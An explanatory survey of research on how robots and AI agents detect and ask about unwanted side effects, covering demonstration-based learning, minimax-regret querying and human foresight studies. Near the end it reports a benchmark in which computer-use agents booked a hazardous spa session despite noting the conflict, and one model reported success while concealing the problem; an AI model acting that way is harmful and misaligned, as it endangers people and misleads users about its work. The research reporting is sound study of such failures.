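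Suppose a laptop variance of 250 has a likelihood of 0.02 for attentive teachers and 0.30 for inattentive ones, while a height variance of 2.5 has likelihoods of 0.40 and 0.10. The robot multiplies the likelihoods for each possible set of neglected features. If all sets were equally probable beforehand, the results are:

| Neglected features | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.008 | 5% |
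| Laptop | 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.120 | 75% |
| Height | 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002 | 1% |
| Both | 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.030 | 19% |

The robot picks the most probable set and asks about the laptop. With four features, it compares 16 sets in the same way.

Low variance doesn't always mean the person was careful, though. If the laptop always stands in a far corner, every demonstration may pass it at a similar distance without anyone trying. Merker and colleagues list such poor coverage as a cause of neglected features, but their test could mistake it for good teaching. People also control things that don't matter to the task, as Rácz and Valero-Cuevas (2013) found in *Spatio-temporal analysis reveals active control of both task-relevant and task-irrelevant variables*, a study of how people hold an object with three fingers.

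The multiplication also assumes that the features vary independently once the robot knows which ones the person attended to. This assumption can fail on a crowded table, where moving away from a person may bring the cup closer to the laptop. Merker and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

### A filter for relevance

Distance to an apple will also vary widely, because nobody cares about it. To avoid pointless questions, the robot first uses a language model (GPT-5.2 in the experiments) to judge whether each feature is relevant to the task. The model's instructions are to keep a feature only if a typical person would expect ignoring it to commonly lead to a clearly undesirable outcome, and to reject the feature if this is unclear.

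So before the person has any say, the language model partly determines whether they neglected a feature or don't care about it, based on what a typical person would care about. An owner who wants the arm to stay away from an inherited bowl might never be asked about it. The strict threshold could also remove features that matter only for mild side effects.

### The sentence and the weighting

The robot inserts the neglected feature into a template, such as "I am uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for demonstrations that focus on it. It then learns from the old and new demonstrations together. In the old set, $\beta$ is low for the laptop feature and high for all the others, and in the new set this is reversed. The weight on the laptop feature therefore comes mainly from the new demonstrations, and the other weights come mainly from the old ones.

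In principle, this can also reveal indifference. If the person doesn't mind where the cup goes, the new demonstrations should keep varying. The robot now assumes the person is attending to the laptop, so it would estimate a weight near zero for the laptop feature.

### Simulated teachers

Merker and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated arm. A simulated teacher gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of the four features, then up to five more that targeted the features the robot asked about. The researchers used the true reward to score the 20 paths that the learned reward ranked highest.

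When people had neglected one feature, the method beat asking about random features in all four cases. When that feature was the cup's height, the robot did well from the start, because paths that were good in the other three respects also tended to stay low. The method also did better with two neglected features, by varying amounts. With four irrelevant objects added to the list, it matched or beat the random questions in every case.

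These teachers suited the variance test very well because they ignored a neglected feature completely, as did the inattentive teachers that the researchers had simulated to calibrate the test. A real person is more likely to pay attention to the laptop some of the time, which would make the two kinds of variance harder to tell apart.

### Twelve people and a real arm

In the user study, 12 people guided a Franka arm carrying a mug. Each person taught it under three conditions:

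- No guidance: the robot just asked for demonstrations.
- Watching: the robot first carried the mug along the path it had learned.
- Sentence: the robot named the feature it was uncertain about.

Each condition included two tasks. Earlier teaching had neglected distance to a person in one and distance to the laptop in the other. Participants gave three demonstrations per task. The researchers combined these with a fixed set of earlier demonstrations and measured how much the learned reward improved, on a scale where 1 is the full range between the worst and best test paths.

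| | No guidance | Watching | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in reward | −0.018 | −0.016 | +0.021 |
| Workload (out of 100) | 28.1 | 28.3 | 25.6 |
| Seconds per demonstration | 17.3 | 14.6 | 16.6 |
| Participants who preferred it | 2 | 5 | 5 |

The sentence led to a significantly better reward than either alternative ($p<0.001$), but the improvement was only about 2% of the range. Differences in workload, time and preference were not significant. Some people who preferred watching liked having a specific path to correct. One person who preferred no guidance said knowing what confused the robot meant having to "think a bit more" about how to explain it.

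In the comparison of rewards, the robot weighted old and new demonstrations differently in the sentence condition but treated all demonstrations alike in the other two, so the sentence wasn't the only difference. Without the weighting, the sentence condition scored −0.017, practically the same as the others. With the weighting in every condition, the sentence condition still tended to do best, but the differences were no longer significant. Most of the measured gain therefore came from the weighting, and the new demonstrations by themselves weren't clearly better for learning.

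Merker and colleagues argue that the weighting is justified only after the person has been told which feature their teaching neglected, since an unguided person may be focusing on any feature. That is reasonable, but a robot that has run the variance test already has an estimate of which feature needs attention. It could apply the weighting without telling the person, and this study doesn't clearly show that this would work less well.

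The sentence did change how people taught. When the robot asked about distance to a person, participants' distances from the laptop varied more than three times as much as without guidance. Focusing on one concern had made them less careful about another. A robot that weighted all demonstrations equally could infer that people didn't care about the laptop, which helps explain why the weighting mattered. *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time* (2018) addresses a similar problem that arises when people correct a robot by pushing its arm, since a push often changes features they didn't mean to correct. Its robot identifies the one feature the person was probably trying to change and learns only about that.

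Participants also differed more on the named feature. For distance to a person, the standard deviation between participants rose from 0.022 without guidance to 0.099 with the sentence, while the average hardly changed. Some participants had thought they should show the robot a safe working distance, and others had moved as far away as they could. The sentence names a feature but doesn't specify what the robot needs to learn about it. Merker and colleagues suggest adding a picture of the intended behaviour.

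### What people notice by watching

Participants also reported which features they had emphasized. With 12 people and two tasks each, there were 24 reports per condition, which Merker and colleagues summarize in a chart:

| What participants emphasized | No guidance | Watching | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the neglected feature | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| The neglected feature and others | 20 | 14 | 11 |
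| Only other features | 4 | 9 | 1 |

People who had watched the robot missed the neglected feature in 9 of 24 tasks, even though they had only four concerns to choose from. People who had seen nothing missed it less often, and they mostly tried to do everything well. The difference could be due to chance, but a visible flaw in one path may also have drawn attention away from the feature that needed teaching.

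Earlier evidence also suggests that people are poor at diagnosing a robot by watching it. In a pilot for *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (2023), five people tried to select which aspects of a scene, such as an object's colour or shape, mattered to a simulated arm's task. None did better than chance. Two selected too many because they weren't sure what would affect the robot. The other three selected too few because they didn't imagine how the scene might change. For example, when the task was to put something on a blue pan, they selected the target's colour but not its shape, since the target they saw was a pan.

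In the main study, 20 people tried to identify what had made a robot fail. They were significantly more accurate after also seeing a *counterfactual demonstration*, in which the robot behaves correctly because something in the scene is different, such as the colour of the goal. According to the paper, people answered once after seeing only the failure and again after seeing the counterfactual, so they may have improved partly because they had a second chance to think.

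### Comparisons instead of more demonstrations

Asking for more demonstrations makes people repeat a task they have already struggled with. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) replaced the extra demonstrations with comparisons between two paths. The robot keeps its estimates for well-taught features, discards its estimate for the neglected one, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then picks the pairs that should teach it the most, which tend to be paths that differ in the neglected feature.

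Twelve people answered ten questions per task about a simulated arm. Discarding the unreliable estimate and naming the neglected feature each significantly improved the learned reward, and doing both worked best. Naming the feature also reduced workload from about 25 out of 100 to about 17. As before, the sentence naming the feature changed how the robot interpreted the answers, so the improvement in reward isn't due to the wording alone.

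Participants rated the physical demand of comparisons at 3.8 out of 100, compared with 31.7 for a separate group who moved the real arm after hearing the sentence. The difference in overall workload was not significant. Comparisons seem to reduce physical effort more than mental effort.

If the robot wrongly decides that people neglected the cup's height in their teaching, it discards a good estimate and has to learn the height feature again from the comparisons.

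Naming a feature can also lead the robot to give it too much weight. In simulations with one neglected feature, rewards improved over the first few questions and then got worse. The simulated person considered only the named feature, so every answer favored being further from the laptop. The method limits the overall size of the weights, so as the laptop's weight grew, the others had to shrink. The robot learned that being close to the laptop was bad, but not how bad it was compared with tilting the cup. One participant also wasn't "sure how much to prioritize" the named feature. Merker and colleagues suggest broadening the question as the robot learns, but haven't tested this.

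### Concerns the participants already knew

In both studies, participants were told all four objectives and heard them again before each condition, so the robot's sentence could only remind them of one they had just heard. Such a reminder is useful, since people do lose track of things they care about. But the studies don't show whether the sentence would help someone who had never considered the laptop. The robot also can't name a feature missing from its list. It would have to detect that feature in another way, such as through a push that its known features can't explain.

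The named feature was always the right one because the researchers supplied it. Neither study used the variance test to find features that participants had neglected, so the test's accuracy on real people's teaching is unknown.

The studies also didn't include people who were indifferent to a feature, since everyone was told to care about all four objectives. Outside a study, someone who doesn't mind coffee near an old laptop might take the robot's sentence as a hint that they should. They would then demonstrate a wide detour, and the robot would learn a preference they don't have. Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot could first ask whether the feature matters. A person who doesn't care could say "no" instead of giving three more demonstrations.

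## Asking in advance which changes a user would mind

A robot can ask whether something matters before it moves and before anyone has taught it anything. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, describe a robot that plans its task, finds what its plans would change, and asks the user about some of those things. In their slides, the robot asks, "Is it okay if I move Box 1 or Box 2?" The user allows it to move Box 1 but not Box 2.

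### Free, locked and unknown features

Here a feature is a single state variable, such as the position of a box or whether a carpet is clean. The robot sorts its features into three groups:

- Free: the robot knows that it may change the feature. Its own location is an example.
- Locked: the robot knows that it must not change the feature. The user may have mentioned a priceless vase.
- Unknown: nobody has told the robot either way.

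The robot treats unknown features as locked until the user says otherwise. A plan counts as safe only if it never enters a state in which a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value. This rules out even temporary changes, such as opening a door and closing it again. (Zhang and colleagues suggest a further category for features that the robot may change if it restores them by the end.)

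### Finding the features that matter

In an invented example, a robot has to turn off a switch in another room. It may move around freely, but it doesn't know whether it may dirty the rug, open the door, move the box or move a vase in the corner. It has four sensible routes:

| Route | Steps | Unknown features it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Over the rug | 10 | Rug |
| Through the door, pushing the box aside | 12 | Door, box |
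| Through the door and around the box | 16 | Door |
| The long way round | 20 | None |

The long way round is already safe, so the robot would ask only to find a faster route. It has no reason to ask about the vase, because no answer would change its route. Zhang and colleagues call a feature *relevant* if the best plan would change that feature under at least one possible set of answers.

To find the relevant features, the robot first plans as though it may change everything. The best route crosses the rug, so the rug is relevant. It then plans with the rug locked and gets the route that opens the door and pushes the box, so the door and the box are relevant too. It plans twice more, once with the rug and door locked and once with the rug and box locked. Neither plan changes anything new, so the search ends without marking the vase as relevant.

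The robot can skip many combinations. For example, locking only the door makes no difference, since the best route over the rug doesn't use the door. Four unknown features can be locked in 16 combinations, but the example takes only four rounds of planning. In the worst case, however, the number of rounds doubles with each additional relevant feature.

### Choosing a question by minimax regret

Zhang and colleagues let the robot interrupt the user once, to ask about at most $k$ features. It chooses them by *minimax regret*. The regret of a question is how much worse off the robot ends up than if it had asked a different question of the same size. The robot works out the worst case for each question and picks the question whose worst case is mildest. In symbols, the maximum regret of asking about the features in $q$ is

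$$MR(q)=\max_{q',\,C}\bigl[u(q',C)-u(q,C)\bigr].$$

Here $C$ is the set of features the user would in fact allow the robot to change, $q'$ is an alternative question, and $u(q,C)$ is the value of the best safe plan after the user answers $q$.

If the robot may ask about only one feature, the example works out as follows:

| Question | Worst case | Steps lost |
|---|---|---|
| Rug | The user would refuse the rug but allow the door | 20 − 16 = 4 |
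| Door | The user would refuse the door but allow the rug | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Box | The user would allow the rug | 20 − 10 = 10 |

The robot should ask about the rug first. Asking only about the box is useless, because the robot can't reach the box without opening the door. If the robot can ask about two features, it should ask about the rug and the door, which again gives a maximum regret of 4. Asking about the rug and the box would give a maximum regret of 8, and asking about the door and the box would give 10.

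The robot doesn't have to evaluate every question. It starts with one question, finds the rival plan that causes the most regret, and adds the features in that plan to a pool. It then considers only questions about features in the pool, and stops when the pool no longer grows. Suppose it starts by asking about the rug. The rival plan goes through the door and around the box, so the robot adds the door to the pool. When it then considers asking about the door, the worst rival plan is the route over the rug. That route adds no new feature, so the robot never evaluates a question about the box. Zhang and colleagues prove that this shortcut still finds a question with the smallest maximum regret.

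Minimax regret does not account for how likely each answer is. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the owner would allow a dirty rug and a 90% chance that they would allow an open door. Asking about the rug saves half a step on average (5% of 10), while asking about the door saves 3.6 steps (90% of 4). The robot would still ask about the rug. Zhang and colleagues also tried scoring questions by expected regret, and report that their method did better than a greedy method except when permission was very likely or very unlikely.

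The criterion comes from earlier work on learning rewards. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) tested a learner that used it on a problem with 1,000 state-action pairs. The learner asked no questions about most pairs and up to eight about a few important ones. It nearly eliminated its regret even though much of the reward was still uncertain.

### Ten carpets on a small grid

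Zhang and colleagues tested the 2018 method in simulation on a 6-by-6 grid with 10 randomly placed carpets, each an unknown feature. The robot preferred walking on carpets because bare cells usually reduced its reward and carpets never did. The left column and the top row never had carpets, so a safe route always existed. Over 1,500 trials, the researchers compared their method with trying every combination of relevant features, a greedy method, two kinds of random question, and asking no question.

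They scored questions by maximum regret, on a scale from 0 for the best possible question to 1 for a useless one. Their method scores 0 by design, so the other methods' scores are more informative. The greedy method was often just as good when the robot could ask about only a few features, and it took less computing time. It did worse by comparison as that number grew, and the gap was widest when the robot could ask about four of 10 relevant features. When the robot could ask about nearly all of them, even random questions did well. The scale doesn't show how many steps a good question would save.

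The method can become very slow. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) ran it on five kinds of grid problem with every feature unknown and $k=2$. It solved none of them within 30 minutes, because it had too many possible plans to compute.

The researchers' own robot starts from the reward the user wrote and a model of how the user thinks the world works. It treats any state the user expected it to visit as acceptable, and asks about other states only when it needs to enter them or can't reach a state that might be a goal. It averaged between 1.4 and about 14 questions per problem, on grids of up to 12 by 12 cells, and never took more than five minutes. But it needs information about what the user believes, which the researchers supplied.

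### Looking for any safe plan

The 2018 method improves a safe plan the robot already has. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) covers the harder case where the robot has no safe plan to start with. The robot asks about one feature at a time until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists, trying to ask as few questions as possible.

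Suppose the long way round is blocked and the box now fills the passage behind the door. The robot can either cross the rug or open the door and move the box. It estimates a 50% chance that the user will allow it to cross the rug, and an 80% chance each for opening the door and moving the box.

The robot should ask about the rug first, which takes 1.9 questions on average, because a "yes" ends the questioning and a "no" leaves only one route to check. It could instead start with the route most likely to be allowed, which involves both the door and the box and has a 64% chance. It would then ask about the door first and need 2.16 questions on average.

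Zhang and colleagues find such questions by writing the problem as two lists of sets:

- The robot has a safe plan once it has a "yes" in each of {rug, door} and {rug, box}.
- It has proved that no safe plan exists once it has a "no" in each of {rug} and {door, box}.

Picking items so that every set on a list contains at least one of them is a *set-cover problem*, a standard problem in computer science. The difference here is that the robot can pick the feature but not the answer. It therefore scores each feature by its expected progress on both lists:

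$$h = p\times\frac{\text{yes-sets containing it}}{\text{all yes-sets}}+(1-p)\times\frac{\text{no-sets containing it}}{\text{all no-sets}},$$

where $p$ is the probability that the user allows the change. The rug scores $0.5\times\frac22+0.5\times\frac12=0.75$. The door and the box each score $0.8\times\frac12+0.2\times\frac12=0.5$. The robot asks about the rug, crosses off the sets that the answer covers, and recalculates.

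Always choosing the feature with the most expected progress would be close to the best strategy if the robot knew which list it was going to complete. The robot doesn't know this, and Zhang and colleagues have no such guarantee for the combined score.

The combined score can go wrong when one outcome is much more likely. Suppose every route goes through a door and then over one of two rugs. There is a 90% chance that the user would let the robot open the door, but only a 10% chance for each rug that the user would let the robot dirty it. The score makes the robot ask about the door first, which takes 2.71 questions on average. Asking about the rugs first takes only 2.09, because two refusals are enough to show that no safe plan exists. A second scoring rule gets this case right by estimating how many questions remain, weighted by how likely it is that a safe plan exists, but it needs more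 computation.

The researchers tested both rules on 6-by-6 grids with five walls and 10 to 14 carpets, running 200 trials for each setting. Both came close to the best possible strategy, averaging very roughly two or three questions. Computing the best strategy took about 41 seconds per question with 14 carpets, and the two rules were far faster. The second rule did slightly better than the first but took slightly more computation. Both did better than the simpler strategies, including one that pursues the most likely route.

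Some of those other methods worked well in narrower conditions, such as trying only to find a safe plan when most changes were likely to be allowed, or trying only to prove that none existed when most were likely to be forbidden. On a 10-by-10 grid with 40 carpets, the robot had five seconds to build its lists and often had to use incomplete ones. The second rule still came closest to the performance of a robot that knew all the answers beforehand and asked only what it needed to confirm.

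These robots started with a probability for every carpet. In a new home, somebody would have to supply those probabilities, or the robot would have to guess them.

### What the user has to answer

The user says yes or no to a named change that has not happened, without watching the robot, moving its arm or rating how bad the change would be. The answer carries at most one bit, but it applies to every state in which that feature has changed, so one "no" about the rug covers every route across it. The robots that learned from random severity labels needed about 500 answers to learn something similar, but they could generalize from one rug to another. Here the robot learns nothing about one rug from an answer about another, although Zhang and colleagues suggest grouping features that are sure to get the same answer.

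The great advantage of asking in advance is that the robot doesn't have to damage anything to learn what the user minds. A poorly chosen question does no harm either, because the robot still follows only plans known to be safe, though it may miss a faster one.

However, the robot can ask only about changes that its model already predicts. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* points out that the relevant features must be in the state representation. Even that isn't quite enough, because the box-pushing robot could have an entry for the type of floor under the box but none for dirt. It couldn't predict that pushing the box would dirty the rug, so it would never ask. Zhang and colleagues assume that the robot knows exactly what its actions do and lacks only the user's opinion of the results.

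In *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (2018), an agent that detects a gap in its model asks an expert an open question instead. A farming agent might ask what matters besides a large, high-protein barley crop, and learn that bad publicity matters too. The answer can be true but incomplete. In the paper's example, the expert doesn't mention that avoiding a fungus outbreak also matters.

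A detailed model can also cover outcomes that people overlook. Mechergui and Sreedharan note that people may not mention an outcome they wrongly believe to be impossible, such as a robot jumping onto a table. If the robot's model includes that outcome, the robot can ask about it. But a more detailed model may contain more relevant features, and planning time can grow exponentially with their number.

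The robot treats every answer as correct. A mistaken "no" leads to a longer route or an unfinished task, but a mistaken "yes" is much worse because it gives the robot permission to do damage. Simulated users answered all the questions in both papers, so the results don't show how often real people would make either mistake about a change they have never seen. The 2020 paper also assumes that people understand the robot's features. A carpet is easy to understand, but Saisubramanian and colleagues say in their 2021 article that finding representations people can interpret is largely an open problem.

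### Stopping when no plan is safe

If the user refuses both the rug and the door, the 2020 robot stops and reports that it can't reach the switch safely. Saisubramanian and colleagues criticize this. When side effects are unavoidable, they want a robot that finishes its task and keeps the damage as low as it can. They also point out that an owner might accept some dirt on the rug if avoiding it took ten times as long. (They describe the 2018 robot as asking only when it has no safe plan, but its main purpose is to improve on a plan that is already safe.)

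The criticism is fair for minor effects. Like other yes-or-no labels, "locked" applies equally to a scuffed door and a ruined heirloom, so the robot can't choose the lesser harm.

The case for stopping is that the user should make this decision, and is now better placed to make it. The robot's question doesn't mention the alternatives, so someone who refuses a change to the rug may be assuming that there is another way to the switch. Stopping gives them a chance to reconsider once they learn that there isn't. The robot could help by reporting which refusal blocks which route, since its lists already contain that information.

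Stopping also makes sense when the damage would be dangerous or permanent, since a planner that puts the task first would go ahead anyway.

The two approaches could be combined so that a robot with no permitted routes left asks the user how bad each refused change would be. The user could then decide whether the mildest was acceptable. In the example, the user would rate the rug and the door and answer one question about the box.

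## Whether people foresee effects they have never seen

When a robot asks whether it may dirty the rug, the person answering doesn't have to think of the rug, because the question names it. But the robot never asks about effects that its model doesn't include and its designer hasn't listed, so somebody has to think of those without help.

A person can be good at one kind of foresight and bad at another. Take the robot vacuum that caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor. People could face four different tasks:

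- *Recognition*: someone sees the vacuum pulling at the hair and realises that this is harm.
- *Judgement*: someone hears that a vacuum could catch a sleeper's hair, and rates how bad that would be.
- *Prediction*: someone learns that the vacuum will run while a person sleeps on the floor, and works out what will happen.
- *Unprompted foresight*: someone takes the vacuum out of its box and thinks of the hair.

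The people who reviewed finished runs of computer-use agents had only to recognise harm, and even they sometimes disagreed about whether an agent had done any. Answering a robot's question about a named change requires judgement, and grading a button before clicking it requires prediction. Evidence on unprompted foresight is the hardest to find, and the best evidence comes from psychology experiments unrelated to robots.

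### A survey of described effects

Most people in the 2021 survey said they would tolerate a household robot that sprays water on the wall, but the survey tested only how people judge side effects. According to Saisubramanian's *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects*, the researchers recruited 500 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, to fill in a screening questionnaire. They then invited 300 of them to take two surveys, one about a Roomba vacuum and one about a self-driving car. They counted 183 valid responses for each (the published paper says 180).

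The surveys described each side effect, such as a bumpy ride through potholes. People chose a low, medium or high level of tolerance, and said whether such effects would reduce their trust in the system. They were generally willing to help the system improve, for instance by giving feedback or marking areas where it could operate safely. They were also generally willing to let it take a longer route, especially in the car, perhaps because human drivers take detours around bumpy roads too.

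These answers support the idea of slack, since people accepted some loss of performance to avoid harm. But the researchers had already thought of the potholes and the wet wall. Someone who would give feedback about a wet wall may never have imagined that a vacuum cleaner could wet one.

### Severity and chance

Even a described effect is hard to judge if it happens only sometimes. Saisubramanian and colleagues give the example of a robot that may slip while pushing a box and scratches the wall in 20% of its slips. If it slips on one push in ten and a scratch has a penalty of 10, the expected penalty for a push is $10\times0.1\times0.2=0.2$. A person labeling the push "none", "mild" or "severe" must combine the damage with its probability, and none of the labels fits well.

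People's estimates of such probabilities depend heavily on the wording of the question. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment by Fischhoff and MacGregor in which four groups estimated how deadly various conditions were. One group estimated how many of every 100,000 people who had a heart attack would die, and its average answer was about 13,000. Another group estimated how many people survived for each one who died, and its average answer was equivalent to 131 deaths per 100,000. The actual figure was 16,250. A robot might likewise get very different answers if it asked how often a push would scratch the wall than if it asked how many pushes would leave the wall unmarked.

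People are also too sure of their answers. In another experiment, participants chose the more common of two causes of death and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they should have been right 99% of the time, but they were right 73% of the time. A 20-minute lecture on probability and odds reduced this overconfidence only somewhat. So a robot can't assume that a person's confident "no side effect" is correct.

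An owner judging their own home may have a further bias. Slovic and colleagues cite research showing that people think they are less likely than average to be harmed by the products they use. They suggest that personal experience encourages this belief, since poor drivers, for example, make trip after trip without an accident.

### Causes missing from a list

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein published the main experiment on omissions in 1978. They showed college students a *fault tree*, a diagram that organises the ways something can go wrong into branches. Theirs covered reasons a car fails to start, with six main branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, the engine, and mischief) and specific causes under each. A seventh category covered all other problems.

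The students had to imagine 100 trips delayed by a car that wouldn't start and divide them among the categories. One group of 93 students saw the full tree. A group of 29 saw a tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and a group of 26 saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches. Every group was told in the instructions that the main categories probably didn't cover all possibilities.

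Students with the full tree put 7.8% of failures under "other" and 39.0% under the three branches that the first short tree left out. If students with that short tree had noticed what was missing, they would have put all of these failures under "other", for a total of 46.8%, but they put 14.0% there.

It helps to compare this with what they would have answered if the missing causes didn't exist at all. In that case, the remaining shares would each have grown in proportion until they added up to 100%, and "other" would have been $7.8/(100-39.0)=12.8\%$. The table makes the same comparison for each group:

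| Group | "Other" if the missing causes didn't exist | "Other" as answered | "Other" if people counted all the missing causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, first short tree | 12.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students, second short tree | 16.7% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics, first short tree | 9.7% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students with the first short tree answered almost exactly as though starting and ignition trouble didn't exist. The second short tree left out batteries, which students with the full tree had considered the most common cause. Students with the short tree must have heard of flat batteries, so ignorance probably doesn't explain their answers.

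The mechanics in the table had about 15 years of experience on average. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. That seems slightly harsh, since the mechanics made about a third of the adjustment needed to account fully for the missing causes. But only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the short one, so the size of their advantage is uncertain. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* similarly found in a later experiment that people who knew more about the subject were less biased by omissions but still didn't adjust for them completely.

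The students may have had reasons other than forgetting. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the effect. People may not think of the missing causes (availability). They may think of a flat battery but count it under "ignition" (ambiguity). Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important (credibility).

In the 1978 figures for the first short tree, all the shares grew roughly in proportion, which fits the first explanation well. In the second short tree, the ignition share rose to 34.3%, compared with the 30.8% expected from proportional growth, so some students may have put battery trouble under ignition. Trust in the tree is harder to reconcile with the instructions, which said the tree was probably incomplete.

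In a second study from the same research, people who saw a short tree thought that cars failed to start less often overall. This is more worrying for a robot's owner, because a short list of possible side effects could similarly make a robot look safer than no list would.

However, the students estimated how much the tree had left out without having to name any of it, so the experiment doesn't quite measure unprompted foresight. Naming the missing causes might be easier, because it forces people to search their memories, or harder, because a vague sense that something is missing would no longer be enough.

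### Imagining that the plan has failed

The *premortem* is a popular way to make people search harder for possible problems. Before a project starts, its leader asks everybody to imagine that it has failed spectacularly and to write down reasons why. A robot's owner might imagine coming home to a ruined living room and try to explain how it happened.

In *Performing a Project Premortem*, Klein supports the technique with a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. According to Klein, the study found that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by 30%. In *The premortem*, Collins compared this claim with the study and found that it overstates the result. Participants who imagined that the event had certainly occurred gave about 30% more reasons than those who considered that it might occur, but the researchers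 didn't assess whether the reasons were any good.

Collins also describes a 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff that did assess quality. They divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six. Each team had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo. The plan came from a real project, so the researchers knew which unexpected problems had occurred. Teams that used a premortem named more risks that an expert panel rated as both creative and plausible, and were better at finding the unexpected problems from the original project.

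This is much closer to unprompted foresight, because nobody told the teams which risks to look for. But they were professionals working in groups on an engineering plan. An owner alone in a kitchen might do worse, or better because they know the kitchen.

Premortems can also direct attention to the wrong causes. In *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021), people who imagined their own failure tended to blame things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck. A robot's designer might similarly blame a careless owner and overlook a flaw in the robot's model. And people don't always act on the problems they foresee. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023) followed ten teams working on year-long projects. The teams named an average of 17.8 reasons why their game might fail, including excessive complexity, but surprisingly few of them scaled back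 their designs.

Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2015), in *Beat the Machine*, took another approach and paid people to find cases where a model was confidently wrong. Participants had to think of cases that the model's own confidence wouldn't reveal, which resembles looking for side effects missing from a robot's model. It is easy to check whether a classifier has made a mistake, but checking whether a robot would ruin the rug requires letting it try or building a simulator that models damage to rugs.

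### Planning around the designer's omissions

*Inverse reward design*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, assumes that designers will overlook things. Saisubramanian and colleagues explain that the agent treats the reward function it receives as evidence about what the designer wants, and allows that the function may be wrong.

An invented example shows why this makes the agent cautious around unfamiliar things. A designer writes a reward for a box-pushing robot while thinking of rooms with tiles and floorboards but no rugs. The reward subtracts 1 for each step and doesn't penalise rugs. In those rooms, a rug penalty of 0, 5 or 10 would have led to the same behaviour, so the designer had no reason to choose one over another, and the robot can't learn anything about rugs from the zero.

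When the robot reaches its first rug, it should still consider all three penalties possible. If it plans for the worst one, it will take up to nine extra steps to avoid crossing the rug once. If it considers the three equally likely and plans for their average, it will take up to four extra steps. A standard planner would treat the zero as the true penalty and push the box straight across the rug.

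This works even if nobody foresees the rug. But the robot also avoids harmless novelties, including a mat that the owner bought for it to drive on. It would do better to ask the owner, who can easily judge whether it should drive on the mat. The robot must also recognize that the rug is new, which it can't do if its state leaves out the floor surface. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that their method doesn't scale to large, complex settings.

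### When an agent can identify a hazard but goes ahead

Language models are trained on accounts of far more accidents than any household has had, so they might supply the foresight that people lack. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether computer-use agents act on this kind of knowledge. In one task, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for a client, Mei. The session page lists the hot tub at 40°C, and a note in her client record says that she is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38°C. Neither page contains a warning about this session, so the agent has to combine them to predict the harm.

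The benchmark has 600 scenarios, each in several versions. One version changes a single fact so that the booking is safe. In another, the user's instruction states the hazard in one sentence. The researchers counted harmful bookings from the website's logs.

General-purpose models such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi-K3 made the harmful booking in 71% to 92% of runs without extended reasoning, and in 18% to 52% with it. When the user stated the hazard, the models made the harmful booking in only 1% to 22% of runs. They completed at least 92% of the safe versions, so poor booking ability alone doesn't explain the results.

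The agents had nearly always opened the page they needed. When Zhou and colleagues showed a model the same pages and asked whether to proceed, it blocked the booking. In many harmful runs, the reasoning models wrote down the conflict before they confirmed the booking. One DeepSeek model did this in 81% to 87% of harmful runs, then reported success to the user without mentioning the problem.

The same warning stopped agents far more often when it was in the user's instruction than when it was on a page. A control test that replaced safety limits with budget limits showed that facts on the screen generally had a weak effect on the agents' actions, though safety facts had a somewhat stronger one.

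The latest proprietary models in the test, from Anthropic and OpenAI, made the harmful booking in at most 3.6% of runs. In three of the five set-ups, this was partly because they did less work overall, completing only 24% to 66% of the safe versions. But GPT-6.1-sol at low effort made the harmful booking in 3.6% of runs and completed 84% of the safe versions, so a model can have good foresight and still do useful work.

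Two people also judged 36 of the hazards, and they would not have gone ahead with a harmful request in any of their 144 judgements. This suggests that people predict such harms easily when they have the facts in front of them. But they knew they were there to judge the requests, and a receptionist working through forty bookings might miss the conflict. A fair comparison is with the models that answered a direct question about the pages, which also did well.

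### What could help

The remedies mostly work by giving people an easier task. For example, an owner who watches the robot's plan in simulation before it runs only has to recognize a side effect, not predict it. But designers build the simulators, and Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that simulators have gaps for the same reasons as the agents' own models. If nobody programmed the simulated rug to get dirty, the owner sees a box cross a rug that stays clean, and still has to predict the dirt. Watching a robot also isn't a reliable way to test it. The people who watched a robot arm missed the feature their teaching had neglected.

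With a checklist, the owner only has to judge the listed effects, without having to think of them unprompted. The fault-tree experiments suggest that the list should be long, and that the owner should write down their own worries before the printed categories can narrow their thinking.

The items can come from other people's accidents. Saisubramanian and colleagues set up a public repository where researchers can report side effects they have come across. An owner in a country where few people sleep on the floor could read there about the vacuum and the hair. Some cases will still be too local to appear on any list. In Boston, self-driving cars stopped for seagulls that wouldn't move, because the cars lacked the information that edging forward would startle the birds.

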